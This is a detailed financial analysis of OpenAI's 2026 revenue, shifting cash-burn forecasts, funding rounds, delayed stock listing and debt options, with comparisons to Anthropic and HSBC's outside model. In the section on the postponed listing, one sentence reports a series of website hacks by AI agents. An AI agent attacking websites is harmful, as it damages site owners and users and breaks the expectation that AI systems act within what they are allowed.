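OpenAI also undercharged most users for GPT-6.2 by mistake. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* quotes an OpenAI manager who announced a correction on November 25 and told subscribers they would reach their usage limits 40 percent faster on the flagship model. The mistake lasted about a week, so it probably cost OpenAI little, but some subscribers may now buy extra credits or a more expensive plan.

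Two flat months barely affect the forecast for 2026, but they make OpenAI's newer forecast of about $105 billion for 2027 harder to reach.

| Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | Growth during 2027 needed for $105 billion (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| $70 billion | 2.1 times |
| $50 billion | 3.8 times |

The calculation assumes steady growth through the year. The July presentation implies less revenue in 2027, about $69 billion to $90 billion, which OpenAI could reach from $50 billion by growing 1.8 to 2.9 times. In OpenAI's favor, its sales grew 1.7 times in one quarter of 2026. Two months is also a short time, and sales could pick up again with the next good model. Forlini reports that OpenAI describes its advertising as "scaling rapidly" and is selling cybersecurity products under the name Daybreak.

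### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 and kept its lead in the third.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7 (own calculation) | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 (own calculation) | 11.5 | 17.0 |

Dina reports that Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from its stock market filing, which also shows an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI lost more than 20 times that amount on lower revenue.

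Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud partners. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a model and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and a $16 cost, while OpenAI records only its $84 share as revenue on certain partner sales. Both end up with $84. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills interviewed, says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

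The difference in method explains only a small part of Anthropic's lead. Half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud partners in 2025, according to KSL. If that was still true in the third quarter of 2026, the partners kept about $1.4 billion, and Anthropic would have reported $15.6 billion under OpenAI's method, which is still more than OpenAI reported. If the disputed $70 billion were a fair estimate of OpenAI's sales under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's third quarter would have come to about $14 billion (own calculation), also less than Anthropic's.

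OpenAI could report revenue closer to $350 billion by adopting Anthropic's accounting method, which counts the partners' share of sales as revenue. This would not reduce its cash burn, because it would also have to record that share as a cost.

Anthropic's results are good evidence that AI revenue can grow extremely fast. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about as much as in all of 2025, and it grew another 144 percent in the second quarter before growth slowed to 47 percent in the third. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same business customers, so OpenAI may have to take some of the revenue it needs for its 2030 target from Anthropic.

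### How long other companies took

Several large companies have grown from roughly $36 billion in yearly revenue to $350 billion. The figures below are from their annual reports.

| Company | Start | End | Years | Average growth per year (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $34 billion in 2010 | $386 billion in 2020 | 10 | 27 percent |
| Google (Alphabet) | $38 billion in 2011 | $350 billion in 2024 | 13 | 19 percent |
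| Apple | $37 billion in 2008 | $366 billion in 2021 | 13 | 19 percent |
| OpenAI's plan | $36 billion in 2026 | $350 billion in 2030 | 4 | 77 percent |

Apart from Nvidia's growth, this evidence makes OpenAI's plan look almost impossible. Nvidia's revenue grew eightfold in three years, from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $216 billion in the one that ended in January 2026, which is faster than OpenAI plans to grow.

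Nvidia had some advantages that OpenAI lacks. A handful of very rich companies bought most of its chips, often before they knew how they would earn the money back, and a chip shortage let Nvidia charge high prices. OpenAI has to persuade hundreds of millions of people and many companies to pay, and it has been cutting its prices. Nvidia's growth also came largely from AI companies and their cloud suppliers preparing for future demand, whereas OpenAI's revenue has to come from that demand itself.

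## How the forecast has changed since 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI expected revenue of about $200 billion for 2030. It raised that to more than $280 billion in February 2026 and to $350 billion in July. Expected costs rose by more, so the deficit in the July presentation is much larger than in the 2025 plans, though slightly smaller than in a May 2026 forecast.

| Date | Cash burn | Compute | Revenue in 2030 |
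|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $115 billion through 2029 | more than $150 billion, 2025 to 2030 | about $200 billion |
| November 2025 | no new total; operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 | no total | about $200 billion |
| February 2026, told to investors | no total | about $600 billion through 2030 | more than $280 billion |
| February 2026, internal documents | $111 billion more than before, through 2030 | $665 billion through 2030 | about $280 billion (own calculation) |
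| May 2026 | $305 billion, 2026 to 2030 | no total | no figure |
| July 2026, Wall Street Journal report | no total | $750 billion through 2030 | no figure |
| July 2026 presentation | $278 billion, 2026 to 2030 | $856 billion, 2026 to 2030 | $350 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 | no new total | no new figure |

### Which figures can be compared

The $115 billion and $278 billion forecasts cover different years. The earlier forecast includes 2025 and leaves out 2030, when OpenAI expected a $38 billion surplus. The same plan implied a cash burn of about $69 billion for 2026 to 2030 (own calculation), so the projected burn for those years has roughly quadrupled, rather than doubled as the two totals suggest.

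The November figures come from documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that summer, not from a new forecast. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report on those documents. OpenAI expected to burn 57 percent of its revenue in 2026. On revenue of $30 billion, that is $17 billion, the same as in the September plan.

The $74 billion forecast for 2028 is an operating loss. The cash burn forecast for that year was $47 billion, and most of the difference is probably pay in shares and other non-cash costs. By February 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion in 2028, about 80 percent more than the earlier cash burn forecast (own calculation). Comparing the $85 billion with the $74 billion operating loss would understate the increase at 15 percent.

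Some articles also call the cash burn "spending". *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) uses the word for the five-year figure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* puts OpenAI's 2025 spending at $8 billion, although the company's audited costs that year were $34 billion.

The compute totals are harder to compare because Wong's $150 billion for 2025 to 2030 is almost certainly only part of OpenAI's computing bill. The revenue and cash burn in that plan imply total spending of about $600 billion over 2026 to 2030 (own calculation, with 2029 revenue estimated). If compute were only a quarter of that, OpenAI would have had to spend $450 billion on staff, marketing and everything else.

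OpenAI also had two compute totals in February 2026. It gave investors a figure of roughly $600 billion, according to PYMNTS, while its internal documents listed $665 billion for training and running models. The two sets of figures probably come from the same plan, because the internal revenue forecasts for 2030 ($150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from business products, $47.5 billion from developers and $15 billion from hardware and other new products) add up to $282.5 billion. So the 11 percent gap between the compute totals is not enough to show that OpenAI changed its plans.

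The same caution applies to the July figures. 鲍 and 张 describe the Wall Street Journal's $750 billion as spending on cloud infrastructure. The $856 billion covers "compute and infrastructure", which could also include OpenAI's own chips and its site in Georgia. Stan calculates that $856 billion is 43 percent more than February's $600 billion, but comparing the most similar figures gives a smaller increase. The totals described as compute or cloud spending rose 25 percent, from $600 billion to $750 billion, and those in OpenAI's private documents rose 29 percent, from $665 billion to $856 billion (own calculation). OpenAI probably raised its computing plans by between a quarter and a third in five months.

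### Cash flow year by year

The Decoder reproduces yearly figures from three versions of the forecast. Each version's total for 2026 to 2030 can be compared with the May and July totals if they all measure cash in the same way.

| Cash flow, billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total (own calculation for the first three rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 |
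| Summer 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 |
| February 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 |
| May 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | −305 |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | −278 |
| December 2026 | −45 | −40 | – | – | – | – |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to bring in $14 billion more than it spent over these five years. About a year and a half later, it expected to burn $278 billion.

The $278 billion was $27 billion less than OpenAI had forecast in May, as Stan points out, though many outlets reported it as alarming news. 鲍 takes the drop as a sign that sales were going better than expected, while Stan puts more weight on supplier financing. Either could be right, since $27 billion is only about 3 percent of the revenue in the plan, and small changes in the assumptions would produce it.

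The July figure is 9 percent lower than May's but 55 percent higher than February's (own calculation). The projected deficit grew by $126 billion between February and May, which got very little attention even though it was a larger increase than the widely reported February revision. OpenAI's new Amazon contract, which added $100 billion over eight years, may explain some of the growth. If OpenAI pays evenly from 2026, about $60 billion of that would be due by the end of 2030. That is at most half of the increase, and less if the February forecast already included the contract.

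OpenAI's forecast for 2030 stayed at a surplus of about $40 billion throughout, even as its forecast for 2028 went from a burn of $11 billion to one of $85 billion and its forecast for 2029 went from a surplus to a large deficit. Higher revenue and higher costs are unlikely to have canceled out twice by chance, and only in the last year of the plan. More likely, OpenAI's planners treat a profitable 2030 as a goal and adjust the other assumptions until they reach it. If so, the forecast surplus is weak evidence that the business will be profitable by then.

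### Why the deficit grew between February and July

It would be natural to blame computing costs for the larger deficit, but expected revenue rose by nearly as much.

| 2026 to 2030, billions of dollars | February 2026 | July 2026 | Change (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 650 to 680 (own calculation) | 840 | +160 to +190 |
| Compute | 665 | 856 | +191 |
| Everything else, net (own calculation) | 164 to 194 | 262 | +68 to +98 |
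| Cash burn | 179 | 278 | +99 |

The lower revenue estimate for February assumes steady growth from $62 billion in 2027 to $282 billion in 2030. The higher one adds 27 percent to the previous plan, because The Decoder reported that OpenAI raised its revenue projections by that much.

On these estimates, most of the increase in cash burn comes from costs other than compute. Besides staff and marketing, these could include the consumer devices OpenAI is developing and deposits for later computing capacity. If "compute and infrastructure" is the broader category, the July compute figure includes items that February's left out, so the other costs rose by more than the table shows.

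### The December revision

In early December, The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than the $25 billion it had forecast in February, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI may already have raised its 2026 forecast in the July presentation, but the yearly cash flows from that presentation are not public.

OpenAI lowered its forecast for 2027, which had been $57 billion, though this change got less attention. Its combined forecast for 2026 and 2027 rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, because it now expects to burn more of the cash in 2026 and less in 2027.

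OpenAI also raised its forecasts for both revenue and spending over the two years by about $50 billion, so the revision appears to be more than a change in timing.

| Billions of dollars | 2026, February forecast | 2026, December forecast | 2027, February forecast | 2027, December forecast | Two-year change (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 35 | 62 | 105 | +48 |
| Cash burn | 25 | 45 | 57 | 40 | +3 |
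| Cash spent (own calculation) | 55 | 80 | 119 | 145 | +51 |

Cash spent is revenue plus cash burn, which treats all revenue as cash that arrives in the same year.

Half of the extra spending falls in 2026, which is nearly over, while almost all the extra revenue is projected for 2027. If OpenAI spends $145 billion in 2027 but earns only the $69 billion to $90 billion that the July presentation implies, it will burn $55 billion to $76 billion instead of $40 billion (own calculation).

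The quarterly figures also make the $40 billion forecast for 2027 look optimistic. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 金融界 reports, which leaves $41.3 billion for the rest of the year, or almost $14 billion a quarter. The latest quarters are probably above that average, because spending accelerated in the second half. If the second-quarter burn was about equal to that quarter's adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion, OpenAI is now burning about $15.6 billion a quarter, or $62 billion a year (own calculation). To meet the 2027 forecast, it would have to cut that by a third while increasing its total spending.

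*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) attributes the higher burn mainly to computing contracts and hardware development, including the Jalapeño chip and a consumer device. Some hardware costs may be temporary, but the computing contracts run for years.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has also revised the five-year total. 金融界 and 杨 give no new total, and Dina still cites the $278 billion from July. If that total stands, OpenAI would burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, about twice the $97 billion in its February forecast for those years (own calculation). If it also still expects a $39 billion surplus in 2030, it would burn $232 billion in 2028 and 2029 combined. It may instead have lowered the total because it now expects higher revenue in 2027, or raised it because of the faster spending.

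### Forecasts and results for 2025

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, 31 percent above its internal target of $10 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites the Financial Times for that target. But OpenAI had raised its forecast to about $13 billion during the year, and revenue beat the new forecast by only 1 percent.

| 2025, billions of dollars | Early forecast | Forecast in the second half of 2025 | Result |
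|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 13 | 13.1 |
| Cash burn | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Cash spent (own calculation) | 17 | 22 | 21 |
| Costs in the audited accounts | – | – | 34 |

The early column assumes that the $10 billion revenue target and the $7 billion cash burn belong to the same plan.

Smith's $22 billion figure for OpenAI's 2025 spending was most likely a cash figure, because it equals the forecast revenue of $13 billion plus the forecast cash burn of $9 billion. The $34 billion in the accounts includes non-cash costs, so it doesn't show an overrun. OpenAI spent about $21 billion in cash, slightly less than forecast.

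The $8 billion sometimes appears as a loss. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gets about $8 billion by excluding a change in investor valuations from the net loss, and presents this as a better measure of the underlying business. Excluding that charge alone isn't enough, because on Zitron's figures the full net loss without it was still $18.8 billion (own calculation). Reaching $8 billion also requires excluding other non-cash costs, which brings the result close to the cash burn.

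In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) reserves judgment on the accounts because they were leaked, but audited figures are still much more reliable than any of the forecasts.

According to the accounts, total costs grew 2.7-fold in 2025 (own calculation), more slowly than revenue. Sales and marketing costs grew fastest, from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion. OpenAI received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, both shareholders. If all of this counted as revenue, it made up about 9 percent of OpenAI's sales (own calculation).

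OpenAI missed some of its other targets for the year, including its gross margin target. It aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but had 910 million in early 2026, according to The Decoder. By the autumn it had 1.2 billion.

### What the record shows about errors

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $3 billion above its early target, and its cash spending was about $4 billion above. For 2026, it expects revenue to be $5 billion above the February forecast and cash spending to be $25 billion above (own calculation). Higher sales require more inference, but $5 billion of extra revenue can hardly explain $25 billion of extra spending.

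OpenAI's forecast for its 2026 cash burn also rose with each revision. It was $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion that summer, $25 billion in February 2026 and $45 billion in December, a more than fivefold increase in less than two years. By contrast, the revenue forecast for 2026 has stayed between $30 billion and $36 billion since the summer of 2025.

Part of this is due to decisions OpenAI made after each forecast. Smith pointed out in November 2025 that the summer documents predated its latest computing deals, so spending was likely to be higher than planned. Altman, the chief executive, defended those deals by arguing that too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk to OpenAI than too much. A company with that view will tend to buy more capacity whenever it can get the money. Its cost forecasts will then be too low even if it correctly estimates the price of everything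 it planned to buy.

OpenAI sometimes cuts costs. TechSpot reports that it shut down its video model Sora in 2026. Smith had suggested that the Sora 2 app might be costing millions of dollars a day. Even at $5 million a day, the shutdown would save less than $2 billion a year (own calculation), which is less than a tenth of the $20 billion by which the 2026 burn exceeds the February forecast.

Forecasts in this industry can also be too pessimistic. Anthropic expected to burn about a third of its revenue in 2026 and break even in 2028, according to Smith. 杨 reports that the company had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had planned for its costs to grow more in line with revenue, so higher-than-expected sales helped its cash flow much more than they helped OpenAI's.

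If OpenAI keeps making the same kind of error, it will earn its $350 billion in 2030 but burn more than $278 billion by then. However, the record covers only one complete year and one nearly complete year, and demand for AI grew very fast in both. OpenAI's sales didn't fall far short of its plan in either year, so the record offers little evidence of how quickly the company would cut spending if they did. The flat sales of October and November 2026 may provide the first such test. OpenAI expects to earn most of the $840 billion from 2028 to 2030, and the forecasts for those years can't be checked against results yet.

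## Where the cash is to come from

OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026. That leaves $156 billion of the projected $278 billion cash burn to cover by the end of 2030 (own calculation). This money has to come from cash OpenAI already had, from borrowing, or from selling more shares privately or on the stock market.

### The $122 billion round

SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion before the March round. The $852 billion in the headlines includes the $122 billion raised in that round.

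OpenAI's $122 billion round included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The other $12 billion came from Microsoft, many investment firms, and individuals, who put in more than $3 billion through their banks.

OpenAI (2026) described the $122 billion as "committed capital", which means that investors had promised it but had not yet paid all of it.

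| Payments in 2026 | Billions of dollars | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, unconditional part | 15 | due March 31 |
| SoftBank | 30 | $10 billion each in April, July and October |
| Amazon, conditional part | 35 | $13.7 billion by the end of June, $21.3 billion in July |
| Nvidia and all others | 42 | assumed at closing |

If Nvidia and the smaller investors paid at closing, OpenAI received about $67 billion by the start of April and the other $55 billion over the next six months (own calculation).

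Only Amazon's $35 billion depended on conditions. Amazon had to pay if OpenAI reached a milestone or listed its shares, and the commitment would have expired at the end of 2028. GeekWire found that the milestone is blacked out in the public version of the contract. Amazon had paid the full amount by the end of July. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon didn't disclose in its securities filing which milestones triggered the payments.

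Amazon may not have been obliged to pay the $35 billion when it did. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes an earlier Amazon report, in which the company must buy the remaining shares only if it has "not done so previously", so it could also buy them early. Meeting either condition would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares together, but it paid in two parts. Unless a single purchase ran across the end of June, at least the first part was probably voluntary. OpenAI's confidential filing for a listing in June can't have forced the payment, because Amazon could have waited until OpenAI filed publicly. The $35 billion is therefore good evidence that Amazon wanted the shares, but not that OpenAI met its secret target.

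SoftBank paid with borrowed money. It took out $10 billion of short-term loans for its April payment and another $10 billion for July (SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026)). It funded the last payment by selling $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier. Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026) describes the sale as the largest ever of its kind by a company. SoftBank has now invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owns 13 percent of it.

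SoftBank therefore borrowed about a quarter of the $122 billion invested in OpenAI's shares (own calculation). SoftBank, not OpenAI, has to repay this debt, and it will find it harder to borrow for another round if its OpenAI shares fall in value.

### When the money runs out

In September the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. In 鲍's wording, the money runs out in 2028 at the earliest.

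The December forecasts also suggest that the cash would run out in 2028. OpenAI expects to burn a combined $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, which would leave $37 billion of the $122 billion at the end of 2027, not counting other cash holdings. In February it expected to burn another $85 billion in 2028, or about $7 billion a month. At that rate, the $37 billion would last until June.

The result depends mostly on 2027. The table keeps the $85 billion for 2028 and varies the 2027 figure, using two less favorable ones from the previous section.

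| Billions of dollars (own calculation) | Burn in 2027 | Left at the end of 2027 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's December forecast | 40 | 37 | June 2028 |
| Estimated pace of late 2026 continues | 62 | 15 | March 2028 |
| Spending as planned, revenue at the low end of the July range | 76 | 1 | January 2028 |

OpenAI also has money that the table leaves out. It burned the first $3.7 billion of 2026 before the March round closed, so that round does not have to cover it. It has since raised at least $11 billion more, and it can borrow $4.7 billion from its banks. Adding these three amounts to the $37 billion would fund OpenAI until about the end of August 2028 (own calculation), and whatever it had in the bank in March would fund it for longer.

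A company can't wait until its account is empty to raise money, because investors who know it is desperate will demand a lower price. To enter 2028 with half a year of cash, OpenAI would need about $42 billion, slightly more than the $37 billion. In practice, it has to raise a large sum during 2027.

### The round of autumn 2026

Until this autumn, OpenAI had little trouble raising money. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists the earlier rounds.

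| Round | Raised, billions of dollars | Valuation after the new money, billions of dollars | Share of the company sold (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | 4 percent |
| March 2025 | 40 | 300 | 13 percent |
| March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 14 percent |
| Autumn 2026, target | 20 | 1,250 | 1.6 percent |

In mid-September the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in talks at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion and was pushing for a higher one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or above, but demand fell short and it cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

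OpenAI gave investors until Friday, October 30 to commit, and some reduced the amounts they had planned to invest. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) names investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue as leaders of the round. The timing was bad for raising money, because AI-related shares fell sharply that Friday and investors doubted whether spending on data centers would pay off.

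OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) quotes Friar, the finance chief, as saying that the round was still open. On November 12, CNBC put the amount raised at $15 billion, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on December 1. Both could be right if CNBC counted promises and the Financial Times counted only the part that had closed, but the lower figure is safer to use.

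As of December 2 the round was still open, and OpenAI had given investors more time. It had also turned to wealthy families and individuals. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. This is one adviser's experience, but it contrasts with March, when individuals invested $3 billion.

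The missing $9 billion is a small sum for OpenAI, less than three months of the cash burn forecast for 2027 (own calculation). The difficulty matters more as a sign of what investors will pay. They hesitated over terms that would have given them 1.6 percent of the company, and OpenAI needs almost eight times as much money by 2030.

However, the round at $1.25 trillion may have failed simply because the price was too high, and some investors might still invest at $900 billion. OpenAI was asking for a valuation nearly 50 percent higher than six months earlier, in March. It could probably raise much more if it accepted a lower one.

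### The postponed listing

A stock market listing would let OpenAI sell shares to pension funds, index funds and ordinary savers, many of whom can't easily invest in private companies. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and planned to list in the autumn. A confidential filing lets a company discuss its documents with the regulator before the public sees them.

By late June, however, the New York Times was reporting that OpenAI leaned toward waiting until 2027 to go public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls that SpaceX's listing was a main consideration at the time. SpaceX had raised $85 billion and was briefly valued at $1.8 trillion before its shares tumbled.

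Altman confirmed the delay in an interview with Fortune on September 11 and gave AI safety as the reason. He argued that, given everything happening with safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to ...". He also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list and needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. Garfinkle (2026) likewise reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that markets were not the cause of the delay.

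According to 鲍, some investors gave the Financial Times another reason, which was doubt about whether the stock market would put a reasonable price on a company that keeps losing money.

Altman's safety reason may be sincere. Public concern about AI had grown after a series of website hacks by AI agents, and a newly listed company has to answer to shareholders every quarter. But safety alone doesn't explain why OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, when the reported worry was how SpaceX shares were doing. It is also hard to accept that there was no pressure, since OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors in the same month as the interview. Most likely both safety and financial concerns mattered, and safety was the easier reason to give in public.

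OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027. By its own forecast, the money it raised in March will last at least a year beyond that, so it can withstand another delay of a few months. A delay into 2028 would be much more dangerous unless it had found tens of billions of dollars elsewhere by then.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed in November 2026, raising more than $100 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early December its market value was $1.4 trillion.

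| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion, private round still open | $1.4 trillion, stock market |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.567 billion |
| Valuation divided by four times quarterly revenue (own calculation) | 31 | 21 |

The listing helps OpenAI by showing that the stock market can absorb a very large sale of AI shares, but it does not show how investors would react to OpenAI's heavier losses. Anthropic lost 3 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while OpenAI lost $1.35 (own calculation).

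In other ways, Anthropic's listing makes it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Anthropic first hoped for a $2 trillion valuation, Faisal reports, and the lower price made investors more cautious about OpenAI too. Investors who want a stake in a leading AI company can now buy Anthropic shares and sell them the next day, whereas OpenAI's private investors have to wait for a listing. Anthropic also publishes audited accounts, so investors can compare the two companies line by line.

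OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is only 11 percent below Anthropic's current value, but one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "they do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another", as Dina reports. Two other investors said OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves quickly.

If the stock market valued OpenAI at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, OpenAI would be worth about $820 billion. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' share of sales as revenue, and adjusting for this raises the figure to about $900 billion (own calculation). Both figures are close to the March valuation of $852 billion.

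This is a crude estimate. OpenAI's annualized revenue by the end of September was higher than its third-quarter results suggest, and investors may pay extra for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. But they may also pay less for a dollar of revenue that comes with a large loss. A listing near the March valuation would not be a disaster for OpenAI, but investors who had just bought in at a $1.25 trillion valuation would lose about a third of their money.

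### Borrowing

Both companies also plan to raise money in the debt markets, according to Dina. A lender earns only interest, however well the borrower does, so it cares much less about growth than a shareholder does and much more about the risk of not being repaid.

A lender will look first at whether the business brings in enough cash to pay the interest. OpenAI's doesn't, and by its own forecast won't for several years, so OpenAI would have to pay lenders with money from investors or other lenders. A lender will also ask what it could seize and sell after a default. OpenAI rents most of its data centers, and its most valuable possessions, its models and the ChatGPT name, could lose much of their value in a bankruptcy. Finally, a lender will look at what else the company owes. OpenAI has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars in rent, and if it stopped paying for computing,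 it would soon have no product to sell.

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Many insurers and pension funds have rules that limit or forbid buying unrated debt. Because OpenAI is unrated, fewer lenders compete for its debt, and those who do have to investigate the company themselves. They charge more for the extra work and risk. A rating would let more lenders take part, though borrowing would still be expensive if the grade was poor.

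Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a good rating can borrow at 6 percent and OpenAI has to pay 11 percent. On $50 billion, OpenAI would pay $5.5 billion a year in interest instead of $3 billion. If it had to borrow the interest too, it would owe $68 billion after three years (own calculation).

OpenAI's own bank credit is small. In October 2024 it arranged a $4 billion revolving credit facility with nine banks, which lets it borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again (OpenAI, *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility*, 2024). By March 2026 it had raised the limit to about $4.7 billion with eleven banks and had not borrowed any of it.

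The whole facility would cover about five weeks of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026. Its limit grew by less than a fifth while OpenAI's valuation grew more than fivefold (own calculation). OpenAI may not have asked for more because it could sell shares so easily. Banks may also give less weight to a rising share price than investors do.

So far, OpenAI's suppliers and SoftBank have done most of the borrowing for its expansion. OpenAI could borrow more cheaply against something a lender can take over, such as its planned data center in Georgia, or by selling convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. After a successful listing, it would have new cash and public accounts to show lenders and rating agencies, so debt is more likely to follow a listing than to replace it.

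### How much of the company new investors would own

When a company sells new shares, the existing owners keep their shares but own a smaller part of the whole. This is called dilution. The new investors' part is:

share sold = new money ÷ (valuation before the new money + new money)

If OpenAI raised the remaining $156 billion by selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, new investors would own about 11 percent of the company (156 ÷ 1,406). At half that valuation, they would own about 20 percent (156 ÷ 781).

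The last column of the table adds the $80 billion that OpenAI would be short if its revenue grew at an even pace.

| Valuation before the new money (own calculation) | Share sold to raise $156 billion | Share sold to raise $236 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 11 percent | 16 percent |
| $852 billion | 15 percent | 22 percent |
| $625 billion | 20 percent | 27 percent |

The calculation treats the sale as a single round. OpenAI will more likely sell shares several times, and would give up less of the company if its valuation rose in between. It also gives shares to its staff, and gave them $2.6 billion worth in the third quarter. At that rate, staff would receive another 0.8 percent of the company each year at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 1.7 percent at half that valuation.

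Dilution by itself doesn't make the existing owners poorer. SoftBank's 13 percent is worth about $81 billion at a valuation of $625 billion. After a sale of $156 billion in new shares, it would own 10.4 percent of a company worth $781 billion, a stake also worth about $81 billion. SoftBank loses money if OpenAI then burns the cash without becoming more valuable, or if the valuation falls. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its original 13 percent would be worth about $163 billion.

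Even selling 20 percent of the company would not be extreme, since OpenAI sold 13 to 14 percent in each of its last two completed rounds. Finding enough buyers looks harder. The remaining $156 billion is about one and a half times what Anthropic raised in the largest listing ever, and OpenAI would be raising it while running much larger losses than Anthropic.

Disappointing sales would both increase the amount OpenAI has to raise and lower its valuation, moving it from the 11 percent in the top left of the table toward the 27 percent in the bottom right. Employees' shares would also lose value, so they might ask for more of their pay in cash, which would add to the burn. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to raise more than it needs while its valuation is still high, even if that means accepting a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

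## Whether the plan holds up under outside analysis

The best-known outside model of OpenAI's finances comes from the bank HSBC, which estimated in November 2025 that the company would have a $207 billion funding shortfall by 2030. The estimate is more than a year old, but it was based on a total cash outflow of $282 billion, almost the same as the $278 billion in the July presentation.

The two deficits are similar only because OpenAI now plans to both earn and spend more than HSBC assumed, so neither figure confirms the other. HSBC expected revenue of about $213 billion in 2030, according to *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025). The July presentation projects $350 billion.

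### How HSBC reached $207 billion

HSBC's analysts estimated that OpenAI's cloud and AI infrastructure would cost $792 billion from late 2025 through 2030. The estimate accounts for OpenAI's latest computing contracts, including the $250 billion agreement with Microsoft and the original $38 billion agreement with Amazon. Their revenue forecast assumed that OpenAI would reach 44 percent of the world's adults by 2030, up from 10 percent in 2025, that more of these users would pay, and that AI companies would win part of the digital advertising market.

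They then subtracted the money OpenAI already had or could expect. ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* lists most of the items.

| HSBC's estimate, November 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash outflow through 2030 | 282 |
| Sale of AMD shares | −26 |
| Undrawn debt | −24 |
| Available liquidity | −17.5 |
| Other money, probably from Nvidia (own calculation) | −17.5 |
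| Reserve | +10 |
| Funding shortfall | 207 |

The $792 billion in infrastructure costs probably includes some that OpenAI would not pay in cash by 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $13 billion in 2025 to $213 billion in 2030, infrastructure costs would exceed total revenue over those years by about $310 billion (own calculation). Even without staff costs, that gap is larger than the total cash outflow HSBC projects for OpenAI.

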